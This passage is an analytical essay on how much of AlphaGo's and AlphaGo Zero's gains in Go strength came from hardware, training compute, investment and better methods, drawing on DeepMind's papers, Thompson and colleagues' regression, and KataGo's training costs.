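Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, chart the same development by power consumption. The 176 graphics processors of the Fan Hui version drew over 40,000 watts, and the 48 TPUs of the Lee Sedol version drew about 10,000. At the same power per chip, four TPUs would draw about 800. Silver and Hassabis credit the savings first to better hardware and more recently to better algorithms. The first drop doesn't mean that the Lee Sedol version did less computation, since a TPU does more computation per watt than a graphics processor. The second drop is better evidence of improved methods.

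The older programs could not have made up the difference with hardware. Crazy Stone was 979 points below Fan Hui on DeepMind's scale. If each doubling of computing power added 100 points, it would have needed a machine about 900 times as powerful to catch up, or about 800,000 times as powerful if each doubling added 50. The larger estimate is probably more accurate, since playout programs gained less from each further doubling.

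### Thirty years of programs on one line

Thompson and colleagues gathered 104 results of Go programs since 1990 for which they had both the program's playing strength and the computer's speed, then fitted a straight line relating strength to the logarithm of computing power. In this fit, a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with 246 more points, or 74 per doubling. The line accounts for 49% of the variation in strength between programs, and they conclude that computing power was about as important as everything else combined.

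Most of these are European Go Federation points, with 100 points to an amateur grade, so the line implies a gain of about 0.74 grades per doubling. That is nearly three times the gain for Pachi, which rose two KGS ranks over about seven and a half doublings, or 0.27 ranks per doubling.

The likely reason is that programs on faster computers usually also had better methods. MoGo had a supercomputer and Monte Carlo tree search, and AlphaGo had a cluster and neural networks. Fitting a line with computing power as the only variable therefore counts the gains from better methods as gains from hardware.

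Thompson and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Two quantities that both rise over time can appear related even if neither affects the other, so the researchers also compare the change in strength from one observation to the next with the change in computing power. In this analysis, a tenfold increase in computing power adds 209 points, and computing power accounts for 24% of the variation. The comparison removes the shared upward trend, but consecutive results may still come from programs that use different methods and run on different machines.

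They also argue that engineers know from experiments that more computing power improves performance. This is true of Go, but the experiments that changed only the hardware, such as Pachi's, give the lower figure.

Their rating of 5,135 for AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind's paper has 5,185) is also a problem, because it doesn't come from the European table and makes the line steeper. The effect can be estimated from the published error margins, which imply that the computers' power had a standard deviation of about 1.6 powers of ten. If AlphaGo Zero's rating is 1,500 points too high for the European scale, and its computer was 10,000 times as powerful as the average one, this one result adds about 22 points to the 246. Several versions of AlphaGo would add more, but the mixed scale is probably a smaller problem than the lack of any measure of method.

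Their figures for computing power are rough too. They write that the power used by Go programs doubled every year after 1990 and grew about a hundred billion-fold. But doubling every year for thirty years gives only about a billion-fold growth, and reaching a hundred billion would take more than 36 years. Elsewhere they give growth of 390 million-fold, which fits their measured rate of 95% per year over about thirty years. The larger number may compare the slowest and fastest individual machines, or it may be a mistake. They also estimate that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had against Kasparov. They get this figure by adding the 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors of DeepMind's largest test in 2015 to the 48 TPUs of the Lee Sedol version, although no single version is known to have used all of this hardware.

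The 49% measures how closely the results follow the line, not the share of progress that came from hardware. A better way to estimate hardware's contribution is to multiply the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power by the yearly growth in computing power, which was 0.29 powers of ten.

| Source of the gain from hardware | Points per year from hardware | Share of the 84 points gained per year |
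|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues' line | 71 | 85% |
| Their comparison of successive results | 61 | 72% |
| Pachi's KGS ranks | 26 | 31% |

(The 84 points per year are their average since the 1970s, so the periods don't match exactly.) Grace had earlier found the evidence consistent with hardware producing about half of all progress in Go. Her estimate used a gain of about 260 Elo points from a sixfold speedup in the middle of the range, though she noted that the gain was considerably smaller higher in the range. Half is a reasonable summary for the years after 2006 but too high for the years just before, when faster computers did little to strengthen programs built from patterns and rules.

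### What training cost

A network that chooses a good move in a few milliseconds may still have taken years of processor time to train. The three stages of training for the 2015 AlphaGo took a total of 29 days on 50 graphics processors, equivalent to about four years on one.

That total leaves out the 30 million games DeepMind generated to train the value network. At the speed of the self-play stage, generating them would have taken another 23 days on the same hardware, which raises the total to about seven processor-years.

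The computing power used to train AlphaGo Zero is harder to estimate, because its developers don't state how many machines generated its games. They do report that each move took about 0.4 seconds. If a game lasted 200 moves and each game ran on a machine with four TPUs, the 4.9 million games of the three-day run required about 1,500 machines. The 40-day run, with 29 million games, required about 670. The second estimate is probably too low, because that run used a larger, slower network.

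| Program | Length of training | Hardware | Years of work for one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 29 days, plus generating games | 50 graphics processors | 4 to 7 |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | about 6,000 TPUs (estimated) | 50 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | about 2,700 TPUs (estimated) | 290 |
| ELF OpenGo | 9 days | 2,000 graphics processors | 49 |
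| KataGo, 2019 | 19 days | about 27 graphics processors | 1.4 |

AlphaGo Zero used far less computing power to play than earlier versions but far more to train. DeepMind's paper contrasts the 36 hours AlphaGo Zero took to overtake the version that played Lee Sedol with the several months DeepMind had spent training that version. The training was short mostly because 1,500 machines worked at once. The same work would have taken one TPU about 25 years, several times the chip time that went into the 2015 AlphaGo.

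More training does not explain the whole improvement either, because AlphaGo Zero's network design added about 1,200 Elo points when DeepMind compared designs trained on identical games. Part of this gain came from computing efficiency, since one merged network needs one evaluation and two separate networks need two, but DeepMind considered this the smaller part. All the designs learned from games that AlphaGo Zero played after three days of training, so the test shows what the design added once good training games existed.

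KataGo then overtook ELF OpenGo with between a thirty-fifth and a fiftieth of the processor time for training, depending on how many days of ELF's run one counts. It learned from random play without human games, though it used some Go-specific inputs that AlphaGo Zero had avoided. Its processors were several times as fast as those of 2015, so its 1.4 years of processor time probably involved at least as much calculation as the first AlphaGo's four to seven years. Still, the first AlphaGo needed human games and a cluster to beat Fan Hui, while KataGo overtook a program that had beaten top professionals 20–0 while running on a single graphics processor.

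Developers can also trade training compute for playing compute. Andy Jones measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using AlphaZero-style programs that played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He found that a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

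AlphaGo Zero could run up to about 20,000 simulations in five seconds. If the trade-off Jones measured between training and search applied to Go, a network would need about 4,500 times as much training to play as well without search. His boards had at most 81 points, so this figure is only an illustration, but it suggests why developers kept the search even after their networks had become strong. Training also happens only once, so a team that expects its program to play many games, or wants it to run on ordinary computers, has good reason to use more computing power for training and less for each move.

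### Dividing the gap

There are two ways to estimate how much of the 1,211-point gap between Crazy Stone and the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui came from computing power used during play. One is to run AlphaGo on less hardware and measure how much weaker it becomes. The other is to estimate how much stronger Crazy Stone would have been on 1,202 processors instead of 32, an increase of 5.2 doublings. The second estimate leaves out AlphaGo's graphics processors because Crazy Stone would not have benefited from them.

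| Method of estimation | Points from playing compute | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo cut to 8 graphics processors | 250 | 21% |
| AlphaGo cut to 2 graphics processors | 402 | 33% |
| AlphaGo cut to 1 graphics processor | 959 | 79% |
| Crazy Stone on 1,202 processors, at 50 points per doubling | 262 | 22% |
| Crazy Stone on 1,202 processors, at 100 points per doubling | 523 | 43% |

Four of the five estimates of computing power's share of the gain lie between a fifth and just over two-fifths. The exception is based on the version with a single graphics processor, which was too slow for AlphaGo's design. A programmer who had only that machine would probably have used smaller networks or fewer search threads. A reasonable best estimate is about a third, which leaves roughly 800 points of the gain for everything else.

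DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo's parts give a rough breakdown of the rest of the gain. Going from Crazy Stone to a policy network with playouts added 487 points, the value network added 474, and the cluster added the last 250. The value network's share is the clearest evidence of better method, because AlphaGo used the same 48 processors and eight graphics processors with and without it.

The policy network in Facebook's Darkforest predicted human moves about as accurately as AlphaGo's, although DeepMind used almost nineteen times as much processor time. A small team could therefore have trained a good policy network. AlphaGo's value network took much more computing power because DeepMind had to generate 30 million games for it, which would have been difficult for the teams of one or two people behind most Go programs.

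The long-run Elo trend already includes normal hardware improvements, so an estimate of how many years ahead a program was should subtract only the hardware gain beyond those. If computers doubled in speed every two years, a playout program would have gained 90 to 180 points between March 2012 and October 2015. The Fan Hui version gained about 250 to 520 points from the computing power it used during play, or roughly 160 to 340 more than normal. At 200 points per year, that excess equals one or two years of progress. Subtracting it reduces the version's lead over the trend from 2.5 years to about one or one and a half.

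The correction for AlphaGo Zero is less certain. DeepMind replaced 176 graphics processors with 48 TPUs for the match against Lee, so four TPUs might be equivalent to about 15 graphics processors. In the hardware table, going from two to 15 graphics processors adds less than 200 points, or under a year of progress. TPUs may be considerably more powerful than this estimate implies, so Christiano's deduction of at least two years is possible. Either way, correcting for playing compute removes only a small part of AlphaGo Zero's 10.7-year lead over the Elo trend. Correcting for any inflation in its self-play ratings could remove much more.

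### The case for investment

Christiano offered another explanation for AlphaGo, arguing that fast progress was possible because so little money had been invested in Go before. Brundage made a similar point about staffing, noting that DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20, including researchers with years of experience in computer Go.

The record of spending fits this view fairly well. Thompson and colleagues find that the cost of Go hardware peaked twice, in 2008, when MoGo borrowed a supercomputer, and in 2016, when AlphaGo played Lee. Between those peaks, the small teams behind the leading programs had to choose which experiments to run, while DeepMind could train several kinds of network and build a fast search at the same time.

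But the first peak is evidence against explaining the gain by money alone, because MoGo still played at only about 1 kyu on its supercomputer. A large budget in 2008 would mostly have bought more playouts, which could not easily correct the playouts' recurring mistakes. Even with as many processors as AlphaGo's cluster, Crazy Stone would have reached only about 2,200 to 2,450 points, well below Fan Hui.

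Brundage thought that the same algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman program 10 or 20 years earlier, because computers were too slow. If processor speed doubles every two years, processors in 2005 were about 32 times slower than in 2015. Fifty of them would have needed two and a half to five years to train the 2015 AlphaGo, and fifty processors from 1995 would have needed about a century. A very determined sponsor might have managed the training with 2005 processors, but nobody yet knew that the networks would work.

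Data was less of an obstacle than Brundage suspected. AlphaGo learned from no more KGS games than Google's 2014 network did, and AlphaGo Zero needed no KGS games at all. The scarce data were the millions of self-play games, which a team with enough computing power could produce.

Investment therefore explains the speed of AlphaGo's progress better than it explains the program's strength. Small teams could already have built the policy network. DeepMind's money and staff let it add an expensive value network, run the program on a cluster and build three stronger versions within two years. A smaller group might have taken several years to do the same. Much of the spending also went into finding better methods, so investment and method are not really competing explanations. Once DeepMind had published those methods, others needed far less money and far fewer staff. KataGo's first superhuman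 networks were largely the work of one developer with fewer than 30 graphics processors.
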